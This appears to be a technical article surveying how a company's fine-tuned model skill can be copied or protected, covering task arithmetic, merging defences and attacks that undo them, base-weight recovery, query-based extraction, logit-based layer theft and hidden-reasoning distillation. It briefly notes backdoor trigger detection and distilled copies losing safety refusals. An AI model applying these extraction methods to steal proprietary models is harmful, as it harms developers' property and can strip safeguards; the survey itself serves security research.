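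Even where it works well, differential privacy doesn't keep a general skill secret, because its definition compares datasets that differ in only one record. Removing one of 400 reports of the same seal failure leaves 399 to learn from. The bound of e^ε for one record grows to e^(kε) for a group of k records. With ε = 1 and 400 reports, it is e⁴⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. A useful privately trained model has learned the patterns many records share, and those patterns are a large part of what Norvane's rivals want.

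A guarantee that covers each report separately also gives little protection to a site engineer whose name appears in 300 of them. To protect that engineer, Norvane would have to treat all 300 reports as a single record and limit their combined effect on the weights, or remove the name before training.

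## Experiments that move a capability from one model's weights to another's

A rival who downloads Norvane's published pump model can run it unchanged and get the same fault diagnoses as Norvane. But the rival may want that skill in a different model, such as an in-house assistant that already answers customers in Portuguese. Simple arithmetic on the weights can sometimes combine both skills in one model, with no failure reports and little or no training.

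### Adding a weight difference

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their name for the weight difference between a fine-tuned model θ₁ and its base θ₀ is a task vector:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

They add it to a model with weights θ and the same architecture:

θ′ = θ + λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the addition, and the user chooses it by trying several values on held-out test questions.

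Suppose a base model has only three weights, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and Norvane's training changes them to (2.3, −1.0, 0.1). The weight difference is (0.3, 0, −0.4). The rival's training in Portuguese changes the same base to (2.0, −0.6, 0.6). Adding Norvane's difference at full strength gives (2.3, −0.6, 0.2). The two companies' changes conflict only in the third weight, which the rival's training raised by 0.1 and Norvane's lowered by 0.4. Only one company changed each of the other two. Setting λ to 0.5 gives (2.15, −0.6, 0.4), which disturbs the rival's model less but adds only half of Norvane's change.

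Anyone who has the LoRA adapter file can skip the subtraction and add the adapter directly.

Ilharco and colleagues first tried the method on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs, car models and satellite photographs, and then added the resulting weight changes together. Models that combined two tasks kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on average, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

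Another test was closer to what a rival might do with strangers' models. The team found 427 compatible models on the public site Hugging Face and tried adding each one's weight difference to language models already fine-tuned for four text-classification tasks. The average score rose from 78.1% to 78.6%, a small gain given that the team could pick the best of 427.

Subtraction also worked. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The model's share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the change's direction as well as its size.

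### Ancestry, architecture and separability

Adding weights means pairing them by their position in the file. If two models have matrices of different sizes, the matrices can't be added, and a rival would have to use distillation instead.

Matching sizes are not enough for transfer, however. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with those of three models fine-tuned from it and three from the Mistral-7B family. The differences within the Llama family were tiny and clustered around zero, while those between Llama and Mistral were far larger, although the architectures are almost identical. The study did not test transfer, but it suggests why ancestry matters. Weights at the same position may serve unrelated purposes in two models trained from different starting points, so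 a change that helps one is close to noise in the other. All of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments used models with a common starting point.

A rival might still be able to move a skill between related models. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites work in which Cao and colleagues took the weight difference from instruction training and applied it to another model of the same architecture that had not had that training. For Norvane, this means a customer could try moving the pump skill to a newer version of the base model, provided the supplier had kept the architecture and developed the new version from the old one.

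The skill also has to be separable from the rest of the model. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) concluded that the crucial factor is this separability, which they call weight disentanglement. It means that the change for one task affects the model's behaviour on that task's inputs and little else. Ilharco and colleagues had noticed that the weight differences for unrelated tasks were nearly perpendicular, and suspected that this kept them from interfering. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that adding two weight differences to a base model produces internal features that are roughly the sum of those each difference would produce alone.

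Narrow behaviours seem easier to separate than broad knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan split weight differences into their strongest directions and flagged any input that activated one of them unusually strongly. This caught 93% to 100% of prompts containing a planted trigger phrase, and between 36% and 95%, depending on the model, of prompts on topics that developers had trained models to forget. Diagnosing pumps draws on reading, physical reasoning and vocabulary as well as facts about seals, so it is probably harder to separate than the response to a trigger phrase.

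### Putting science back into a mathematics model

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, by Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes an attempt to restore an ability that a mathematics model had lost, using weights from a general model. The mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the general assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were built from the same base. The mathematics model scores higher in English and Chinese mathematics but has lost much of its ability to answer science questions in nine other languages, from Arabic to Vietnamese.

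Their method, ACT, moves only a small part of the difference between the two models. It first runs the same questions through both and compares their channels. A channel is a single number in a layer's output, and one row of a weight matrix produces it. ACT ranks the channels by how much they differ on average and selects the top 1% for each language. Together, the selected rows held 4.73% of the model's parameters. For each selected row i, ACT calculates

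θᵢ′ = θᵢ(specialist) + λ[θᵢ(general) − θᵢ(specialist)]

and leaves every other row alone. With λ = 1 this would copy the row outright, but the team found that 0.4 worked best. An optional last step fine-tunes the whole model on 1,500 examples for each language and subject, with more channels selected beforehand.

| Model | Mathematics, English and Chinese | Science, nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
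| General model | 78.0% | 25.5% |
| Mathematics specialist | 88.2% | 12.3% |
| Specialist + plain task arithmetic | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| Specialist + ACT | 87.4% | 16.0% |
| Specialist + fine-tuning only | 81.2% | 16.7% |
| Specialist + ACT and fine-tuning | 85.0% | 19.2% |

ACT alone closed just over a quarter of the science gap and lowered mathematics scores by less than one point. ACT with fine-tuning closed about half the gap, but the Chinese mathematics score fell from 84.0% to 79.6%, and the Swahili science score fell below its starting level.

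In this partial recovery, ACT may have transferred the habit of answering properly in Thai or Korean but little knowledge of physics or chemistry. The questions come from GPQA, a set of hard four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score about 25%. The general model scored no better than that, and the specialist scored much worse, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

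Jin and colleagues argue that different abilities occupy largely separate channels, but their figures support this mainly for languages. The top channels for mathematics in English and Arabic overlapped by about 25%, while those for mathematics and science overlapped by 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. On this evidence, a rival would find it easier to isolate "Arabic" than "pump faults in English".

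Plain task arithmetic probably did badly here because long additional training on mathematics had moved the specialist's weights far from the general model's. The team also combined three LLaMA-2-13B models with lighter fine-tuning, one each for mathematics, science and code. Plain task arithmetic averaged 41.6% across the three subjects and ACT averaged 41.8%. Both beat every specialist's average, but ACT scored only 24.3% in science, compared with 28.1% for the science specialist. It might be similarly hard to use task arithmetic to extract a capability from a product with as much extra training as Cursor's Composer 2, though a thief could still copy the whole model.

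### Merging and attempts to prevent it

Model merging means combining the weights of several models into one. In its simplest form it applies task arithmetic to all of them at once:

θ′ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Someone could merge Norvane's pump model with a coding model and a customer-service model fine-tuned from the same base, and sell the result as a general industrial assistant. The merged model is the same size as each of the originals, so it costs no more to run, and mixing the weights makes it harder to prove which models it came from. Newer merging methods reduce conflicts between the models. TIES, for example, discards small weight changes. Where the models disagree about whether to raise or lower a weight, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total.

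Merging works because models fine-tuned from one base usually stay close together, in a region of weight settings that all perform reasonably well. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) proposed PaRaMS, a defence that moves a model far from this region without altering its answers. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, often multiplies two weights together, so a defender can enlarge one and shrink the other by the same factor. For example, changing weights of 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3 leaves their product at 6, but averaging them with an ordinary model's 2 and 3 gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18. PaRaMS rescales weights this way in the attention layers, which relate a text's tokens to one another, and shuffles the units in the layers between them.

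In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that PaRaMS is easy to undo. They merged a CLIP model for recognising scenes with each of seven others. The merged models averaged 78.1% accuracy without protection and 5.9% with PaRaMS. Accuracy returned to 77.8% after a standard matching algorithm put the shuffled units back in order. The team's own defence, MergeLock, mixes the attention weights with random invertible matrices, and the same kind of repair raised accuracy only from 3.8% to 5.4%. The owner can keep the matrices as a key and give them to partners allowed to merge the model.

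MergeLock lasted less than a year. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, pointed out that these defences disguise the base weights together with the fine-tuning, and that the base is public. If P is the secret matrix, the protected weights are

Wᵖ = (W₀ + τ)P

τ is typically hundreds or thousands of times smaller than W₀, so the attacker can look for the matrix T that brings WᵖT as close as possible to W₀. T is very nearly the inverse of P, so applying it removes the disguise.

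Suppose the base weights are (2, 5, −3), the fine-tuned weights are (2.02, 4.97, −3.01) and the secret transformation multiplies them by 10. The attacker sees (20.2, 49.7, −30.1) and gets closest to the base weights by multiplying by about 0.1002, which gives (2.024, 4.980, −3.016). A single factor cannot also cancel the three separate changes made during fine-tuning, so much of the fine-tuning survives.

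Guo and colleagues merged eight CLIP models and measured the average accuracy on the protected tasks. They also tested MergeBarrier, a related defence that uses rotations and approximates part of the network.

| Defence | Merged accuracy | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |

The attacker did not need to know which defence the owner had used. The paper proves that the error in the recovered attention weights is never larger than the fine-tuning change τ. This guarantee is weak because the public base model's attention weights already differ from the fine-tuned ones by exactly τ, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. The paper proposes defending against the attack by pushing the attention weights further from the base during fine-tuning. It reports that this stops the attack with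 a negligible loss of normal performance, but the evidence is limited because the team tested the defence against its own attack.

Two other defences build the resistance into the fine-tuned weights, so there is no disguise to remove. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeGuard, which first spreads the skill over many weights and then reverses a small part of the fine-tuning change in selected places. The protected models lost less than 1.5% of their normal performance. After merging, a Gemma2 model's score on school word problems fell from 69.6% to 1.5%, and its score on a programming test fell from 64.0% to 21.3%. The researchers also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and both failed.

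Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) took advantage of the fact that merging usually dilutes each ingredient. An equal average of eight models, for instance, keeps only an eighth of each one's weight difference. In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, they train a model to work only when its difference is at full strength. If L(s) is the model's error with its difference multiplied by s, training minimises

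L(1) − c · L(s)

for randomly chosen values of s other than 1, with extra weight on small values. The constant c sets the balance between normal performance and resistance to merging.

Protected CLIP adapters averaged 88.1% on their own tasks, the same as unprotected ones, although accuracy on textures dropped from 68.7% to 66.1%. Merging one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones gave an average accuracy of 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when all eight were unprotected. The base model scored 42.5%, so even the unprotected merge gained little. A larger CLIP model provides a better test because its unprotected merge gained more. With the most successful merging method, that merge scored 74.6% against the base's 60.6%, and protection reduced the score to 39.4%. Merging two Llama-3.1-8B adapters trained on school mathematics also made performance collapse.

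Jang and colleagues then gave the attacker some relevant data. Fine-tuning the merged model raised its score to 45.5% with protection and 56.9% without. A method that uses distillation to learn how to combine the models reached 49.2% with protection and 73.8% without. The protection therefore still worked fairly well against an attacker with examples of the task. It made each training step take 1.72 times as long, and the developer has to tune c separately for every dataset.

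The same experiments show that PaRaMS and MergeLock don't suit developers who publish only an adapter. Both methods have to transform the base weights along with the fine-tuning, but people who download an adapter apply it to an ordinary base model. MergeLock reduced the adapters' accuracy from 88.1% to about 6%. The milder form of PaRaMS kept accuracy at 87.6%, but the adapters still merged as well as unprotected ones.

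Norvane could use merge resistance to hinder someone who builds products by merging free downloads. It would do little against a determined competitor, because a protected model still answers normally on its own. A competitor with the weights can query it privately and without limit, then train another model on its answers. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the person merging the models lacks the resources for distillation or expensive retraining.

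### Recovering a base that the developer kept secret

A developer could also keep the base model private and release only fine-tuned versions, so that outsiders have no base weights to subtract. However, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover the base weights from the merged weights of several LoRA versions, without seeing the adapters separately.

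If a secret table of numbers has three rows and three published versions each change a different one, anyone can recover the original by comparing them, because each original row survives in two versions. A LoRA change affects every row of the matrix, but its low rank means that it consists of a few simple patterns. The base is the matrix that differs from every version by only a few such patterns.

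If W′ᵢ is the matrix in version i, Mᵢ its unknown LoRA change and r the rank, the attacker looks for the W and Mᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

The team's method, Spectral DeTuning, handles each weight matrix separately:

1. It takes the average of all the versions as a first guess at W.
2. It subtracts the guess from each version and keeps only the r strongest patterns in what remains, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. This gives an estimate of each Mᵢ.
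3. It subtracts each Mᵢ from its version and averages the results to get a better guess at W.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for 300 rounds on the smaller models and 1,000 on the largest.

The method works better if it starts at rank 1 and raises the rank whenever progress stalls. This change increased the share of matrices in an image generator that met the team's threshold for high precision from under 40% to over 95%. An attacker who doesn't know the LoRA rank can estimate it by subtracting one fine-tuned version's weights from another's. This cancels the base weights and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks.

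Five fine-tuned versions were enough to recover the original weights of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, and of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stable Diffusion versions were adapters that hobbyists had posted online. For the language model Mistral-7B, the experiments used 12 versions with ordinary instruction training and eight with a further stage of training on human preferences. The average squared error per weight was typically around 10⁻¹⁶ or smaller, and the recovered Mistral model gave answers very similar to the original's. The calculation for Mistral took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

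The team made all the Mistral versions itself, from random subsets of the same data, so a real developer's versions might vary more. Higher ranks also make recovery harder. With the number of image-classifier versions held fixed, the error grew sharply as the rank rose from 16 to 32. Recovery from fully fine-tuned versions remains an open problem, since their weight changes need not have low rank.

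The result matters most to developers who use LoRA to make a model safer and keep the unsafe original private. When the paper appeared, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of one hidden base. The method would also help someone extract a skill, because it recovers each version's weight difference along with the base. If Norvane trained a private base on its failure reports and then shipped a dozen LoRA versions to different customers, those customers could pool their copies, recover the base and isolate what Norvane had added for each of them. A customer with only one version could not do this. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but hoped developers might find a training method that would require an attacker to collect an impractical number of versions.

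## Experiments that copy a fine-tuned model through queries

Even if Norvane hosts its model without releasing the weights, a rival can train another model on its answers. Researchers have done this with small classifiers for years, and more recently with large language models. Their success rates can be hard to interpret, because the copy may score well for reasons largely unrelated to the original model.

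### Copying BERT with nonsense

An early experiment on language models used BERT, whose weights Google had made public. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on four tasks and treated each resulting model as a paid service. The attacker had none of the training data but could download the same BERT and fine-tune it on the service's answers.

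Some of the queries were random strings of words, and others used text from Wikipedia. To make a reading-comprehension question, the team picked random words from a passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. People could make little sense of the results.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
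| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

F1 measures how much the words in the given answer overlap with those in the correct one. The yes-or-no result is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With only 9,427 queries, the copy scored 66.8%.

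Fewer queries often worked too. With a tenth of the queries, the copy of the sentiment classifier reached 89.6% accuracy. When the service returned only the chosen label, without probabilities, the copy's accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%.

A copy can do the same job as the original without behaving the same way, so Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement, or how closely the copy's answers matched the original's, whether or not they were correct. The Wikipedia-trained copy's agreement with the original was 86.6 F1 on ordinary reading-comprehension questions but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions. The team took the lower score as a sign of poor equivalence, but another of their tests suggests that this is a harsh standard. Five BERT models trained on the same real data, with different random starting points, averaged only 53.0 with one another on nonsense questions. The copy therefore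 seems to have resembled the original at least as closely as a model trained separately on the same data would.

### The advantage of a shared base

These attacks worked in large part because the public base model already had general language ability, so the nonsense questions only had to teach it the task. An attacker who started from BERT and trained on the Wikipedia-based nonsense scored 86.1 F1. QANet, a small model without BERT's language pretraining, scored only 58.9 when trained on the same nonsense, compared with 79.5 when trained on real questions with BERT's answers.

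The quality of the attacker's base model mattered more than whether it matched the service's. Against a service built on the smaller version of BERT, an attacker using the larger version scored 84.2, while one using the smaller version scored 83.0. An attacker using XLNet, a stronger public model with a different design, copied the large BERT service better than one using BERT did, scoring 89.2.

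Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, studied the copying of LoRA adapters in particular. Their targets were image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to language models. Each consisted of a public vision model with a rank-4 adapter for recognising birds, objects, indoor scenes, food or flowers. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the training pictures, and proceeded as follows:

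1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, turned each category name into varied descriptions of a scene, and a public image generator drew them.
2. The attacker trained a first substitute adapter on ten pictures per category, using the category names as labels. This took no queries.
3. The attacker generated more pictures and ran the substitute on them. If it named the intended category with at least 95% confidence, the picture kept that label.
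4. From the remaining pictures, the attacker sent those with the lowest confidence to the target model and used its answers as labels.
5. The attacker trained the substitute on both groups, gradually blending its own predictions into the labels to reduce the effect of wrong ones. Steps 3 to 5 then repeated until 10,000 queries had gone.

The resulting substitutes scored as follows:

| Task | Target's accuracy | Substitute, same base | Substitute, different base |
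|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |

The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of 96.6%, is the substitute's accuracy on indoor scenes divided by the target's (82.61 / 85.52). With a different base model, the ratio ranged from 48.9% to 76.1%, although the abstract suggests that the attack did equally well there.

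Some of that drop may have come from the quality of the second base rather than the mismatch. Its developers had trained it on a smaller image collection and without category labels. Krishna and colleagues' results with XLNet suggest that a strong but unrelated base might have done better.

When the copy and the target started from the same base model, selecting the queries added little. An older method that queried the target with real photographs reached 92.6% of the target's accuracy on indoor scenes, and sending the synthetic pictures without selection beat the selective method on birds and flowers. Selection helped on every task when the base models differed. When the target returned only the predicted category, without probabilities, the accuracy of the copy trained without selection fell from 75.4% to 67.0% on birds.

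The main comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, a substitute trained only on the synthetic pictures and their category names. Someone who can generate labelled pictures of 67 kinds of room may gain little from querying the target. Norvane's rival would find it harder to generate training data, because nobody can produce realistic reports of a rare seal failure from its name alone.

A student that shares its teacher's base model may also pick up traits that the teacher's answers never mention, an effect called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model,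 although recent work has found transfer between different models when the queries cover many subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the LoRA training method, so it may not be a general benefit of sharing a base. The trait in this experiment is also much simpler than a specialised capability such as diagnosing a pump.

### What token scores reveal

A rival who wants to use the same base model as Norvane must first identify it. If a service returns numerical scores along with its text, those scores can reveal part of the model.

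A language model's last step turns an internal list of h numbers, g, into a score for every token in its vocabulary of m tokens. It does this by multiplying g by a matrix W with m rows and h columns:

z = Wg

The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens when h is only a few thousand. The list z then has 100,000 entries but can vary in at most h independent ways.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and h = 2, and that its scores for any internal state (a, b) are (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). Two prompts return (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5), and a third returns (2, 5, 7, −1). The third list equals 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, so an outsider can conclude that h is 2 without seeing the model.

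For n prompts, the attacker puts the score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If H contains the corresponding internal states, then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ h

With more than h sufficiently varied prompts, the rank equals h. Rounding errors blur this slightly, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition to count the strong patterns in Q and looks for the point where their strength suddenly drops. The same calculation recovers W itself, except for an unknown h-by-h matrix G:

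W̃ = WG

The scores can't reveal G, because a model with the matrix WG and internal states G⁻¹g would give exactly the same answers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on commercial models. The services did not return complete score lists. OpenAI's, for example, gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The team added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token j that would normally have come first. If yᵢ and yⱼ are the log-probabilities returned for a boosted token i and for j, the difference between their original scores is

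zᵢ − zⱼ = yᵢ − yⱼ − B

By repeating this for other tokens, the attacker can build up the complete list.

With OpenAI's permission, the team found that two of its older models, ada and babbage, had internal sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. Recovering the full final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The team also found the sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed all four sizes. They estimated that recovering the final layers of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

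OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped attackers, because they can still find the scores by adjusting the bias until the model outputs a different token. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack.

Unlike distillation, the attack recovers real parameters, but they are of little use by themselves. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, where the calculations are no longer linear. Norvane's final layer may not even be secret, because a LoRA adapter often leaves the base model's final layer unchanged. The recovered matrix WG could still help a rival identify the base model, because it spans the same space as W and could be compared with the final layers of likely public models.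 The paper did not test this, but it follows from the algebra.

### Distilling reasoning that the provider hides

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A student model learns much more from that reasoning than from the answer alone, so commercial providers usually show only the answer and a short summary. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tried to create a substitute for the hidden reasoning.

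Their attacker first collects 10,000 public questions, mostly in mathematics, science and programming, with full reasoning from an open model called the surrogate. Another model shortens each piece of reasoning to a summary in the style of the commercial service. The attacker then fine-tunes an inversion model to work backwards, by maximising

log P(t | x, b, y)

where t is the full reasoning, x the question, b the summary and y the answer. Next, the attacker puts 10,000 different questions to the target. The inversion model invents plausible reasoning for each of the target's answers, and the student trains on the invented reasoning followed by the answer.

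The 10,000 queries to the commercial target, GPT-5.4 mini, cost $173. The team tried two surrogates, DeepSeek-R1 and a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on competition mathematics (MATH500), hard science and mathematics problems (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
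|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Target's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Target's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Weak surrogate's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Invented reasoning, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Invented reasoning, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| *GPT-5.4 mini itself* | 91.4% | 85.1% | 66.9% |

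The paper emphasises that the student scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on invented reasoning, compared with 19.7% after training on the weak surrogate's own reasoning. But the surrogate's reasoning had made the student worse. Training on invented reasoning raised the original student's JEEBench score by only 3.3 points and lowered its programming score.

With R1 as the surrogate, the student gained 15.4 points on JEEBench. It gained just as much from R1's own reasoning, which is free and requires no access to GPT-5.4 mini. A second student, based on Llama, did better on MATH500 and JEEBench with R1's reasoning than with the invented reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect inversion to be most useful against a target far stronger than any open model the attacker has.

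Their best evidence for this comes from a test that treated R1 as the target and hid its reasoning from the attacker. With the weak surrogate, invented reasoning raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%. R1's real reasoning would have raised it to 43.7%, so the attack achieved about half that gain. However, the weak surrogate was itself distilled from R1, which probably made R1's style easier to imitate. MATH500 scores hardly changed in this test, and the team suspects that Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for that benchmark.

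More queries helped. With 15,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the Qwen student reached 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench.

Hiding the reasoning did defeat the simplest attack, since training directly on the answers or summaries made the student model worse. It may give less protection to a model like Norvane's. If a pump model returns only the name of a fault, copying it resembles copying the BERT services, where labels alone were enough to train a copy.

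### Medical and other specialist models

Many studies of specialist models report agreement, which can be high without any copying. If a teacher answers 90% of medical questions correctly and an independent student answers 80%, they must agree on at least 70%. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, use agreement to test attacks on GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law, but they define the attacker's advantage in a more useful way:

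advantage = U(student after B queries) − U(student before any queries)

where U is the student's usefulness on the task. Even this credits the teacher with anything the student could have learned from other training material.

In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) trained Qwen3.5 students in medicine or cybersecurity on about 500 question-and-answer pairs from GPT-4.1, and they report scores from before and after training. GPT-4.1 also helped choose the questions by proposing related topics after each answer, so a question about diagnosing multiple sclerosis might lead to one about the same disease in pregnancy. The attacker never needed to know the student's weaknesses. The averages below cover three multiple-choice or classification tests in each field.

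| Student's parameters | Medicine, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30.9% → 36.0% | 70.7% → 73.6% |
| 4 billion | 45.2% → 48.9% | 76.6% → 78.1% |
| 9 billion | 49.9% → 52.3% | 77.3% → 80.3% |

Each student model could already achieve most of its final score before it was trained on the fine-tuned model's answers. In medicine, the gain from training fell as student size increased, from 5.2 points for the smallest student to 2.5 for the largest, but cybersecurity showed no such pattern. The largest improvement was on one set of medical exam questions, where the smallest student's score rose from 36.1% to 45.6%.

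Even these gains may not all come from new knowledge. In a preliminary test, the team reworded 179 medical questions that a student model had got wrong, and the model then answered 129 of them correctly. It seems to have already known many of the facts but failed to apply them to the original wording. Five hundred good examples from a textbook or an open model might have fixed some of the same failures, but the main comparison didn't test this. GPT-4.1 is also a general model, so the experiment shows how to train a specialist from a generalist, which is somewhat different from copying a company's private expertise.

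Norvane could measure its own exposure more directly by training one copy of its public base model on its fine-tuned model's answers and another on the same number of examples from public manuals, then comparing both with the original base model. Testing common and rare faults separately would show whether the first copy had learned anything that only Norvane knows.

Claims of high fidelity can be misleading. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions to the medical model Meditron-7B and trained a Llama 3 student on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They describe the student as a close copy. But on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers were less similar to Meditron's (0.416) than the original Llama 3's were (0.495). A second measure slightly favoured the student, by 0.348 to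 0.320. Another table gives the student a BERTScore of 0.541 at the same training size, but no figure for the original Llama 3. These results do not clearly show that the student learned any medicine from Meditron.

The evidence for real transfer is stronger when the student starts with almost no ability. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied CheXagent, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, without using any X-rays. When they sent it unaltered ordinary photographs, it mostly returned repetitive reports with no sign of disease. They then had an open language model write varied descriptions of healthy and diseased chests, and altered the photographs' pixels to make their own student more likely to produce those descriptions. CheXagent often responded to the altered photographs in a similar way, for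 example by reporting an enlarged heart and low lung volumes in a picture of a mushroom. They trained the student on CheXagent's reports, and the whole attack took 1,500 queries.

One student began as IDEFICS, a general image-and-text model. On a clinical measure that checks which findings a report mentions and how they relate, its score on one X-ray collection rose from 0.7 to 15.6, compared with 20.7 for CheXagent. A second student began as a version of CheXagent with ordinary language-model weights in place of the clinically trained ones. Its score on the first collection rose from 0.6 to 18.7, and on another collection it reached 25.8, close to the original's 26.1. A real attacker might not have a starting model so closely related to the one being copied.

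The results again depend on the measure. IDEFICS made the better copy of CheXagent on the first collection according to BERTScore, although its clinical score was lower. When the team copied another medical model, Med-Flamingo, the student scored 17.2 on similarity of wording to real reports and its teacher scored 12.8, but IDEFICS had already scored 14.6 before the copying. On correct clinical content, the student scored 1.2, less than half of Med-Flamingo's 2.7.

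### Narrow copies and full equivalents

Zhao and colleagues distinguish attempts to copy a model's general abilities from attempts to copy one particular skill, which is usually all a competitor needs. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) makes this point about programming, where a company may want a medium-sized model only to translate or summarise code. *JudgeStealer* (2026) targets the ability to grade other models' answers, using about 300 or 2,000 queries. One of its measures counts a copy's grade as a match if it is within one point of the target's, which can make the copy look better than it is. On a five-point scale, a model that always answered three would pass whenever the target gave a two, three or four.

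A narrow copy can be excellent at its task and still differ from the original on other inputs. To get as close to a perfect copy as they could, Wang and colleagues trained a substitute on the target's own training pictures, but from a different base model. Its predictions differed more from the target's on unrelated pictures than on pictures like those it was trained on. This difference would hardly matter to a rival selling a bird-identification service.

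Someone who copies a model's useful answers may not copy its refusals of harmful requests. Jahan and Sun trained their student only on answers to ordinary medical questions, and it did not learn when Meditron would refuse. On 50 harmful requests, Meditron gave a substantive answer to 14%, the unmodified Llama to 78% and the student to 94%.

AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, and some of their valuable knowledge may be in written procedures rather than in the model's weights. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) examines whether an attacker can use limited access to a strong commercial agent to reproduce its performance on a weaker open-weight agent, without changing the weaker agent's model or tools. It reports that having the strong agent's authentic procedures does not guarantee success, because the weaker agent may be unable to carry them out. Similarly, Norvane's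 diagnostic checklist might not help someone whose model could not interpret the test readings.

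## Tests of defences that alter or mark a model's outputs

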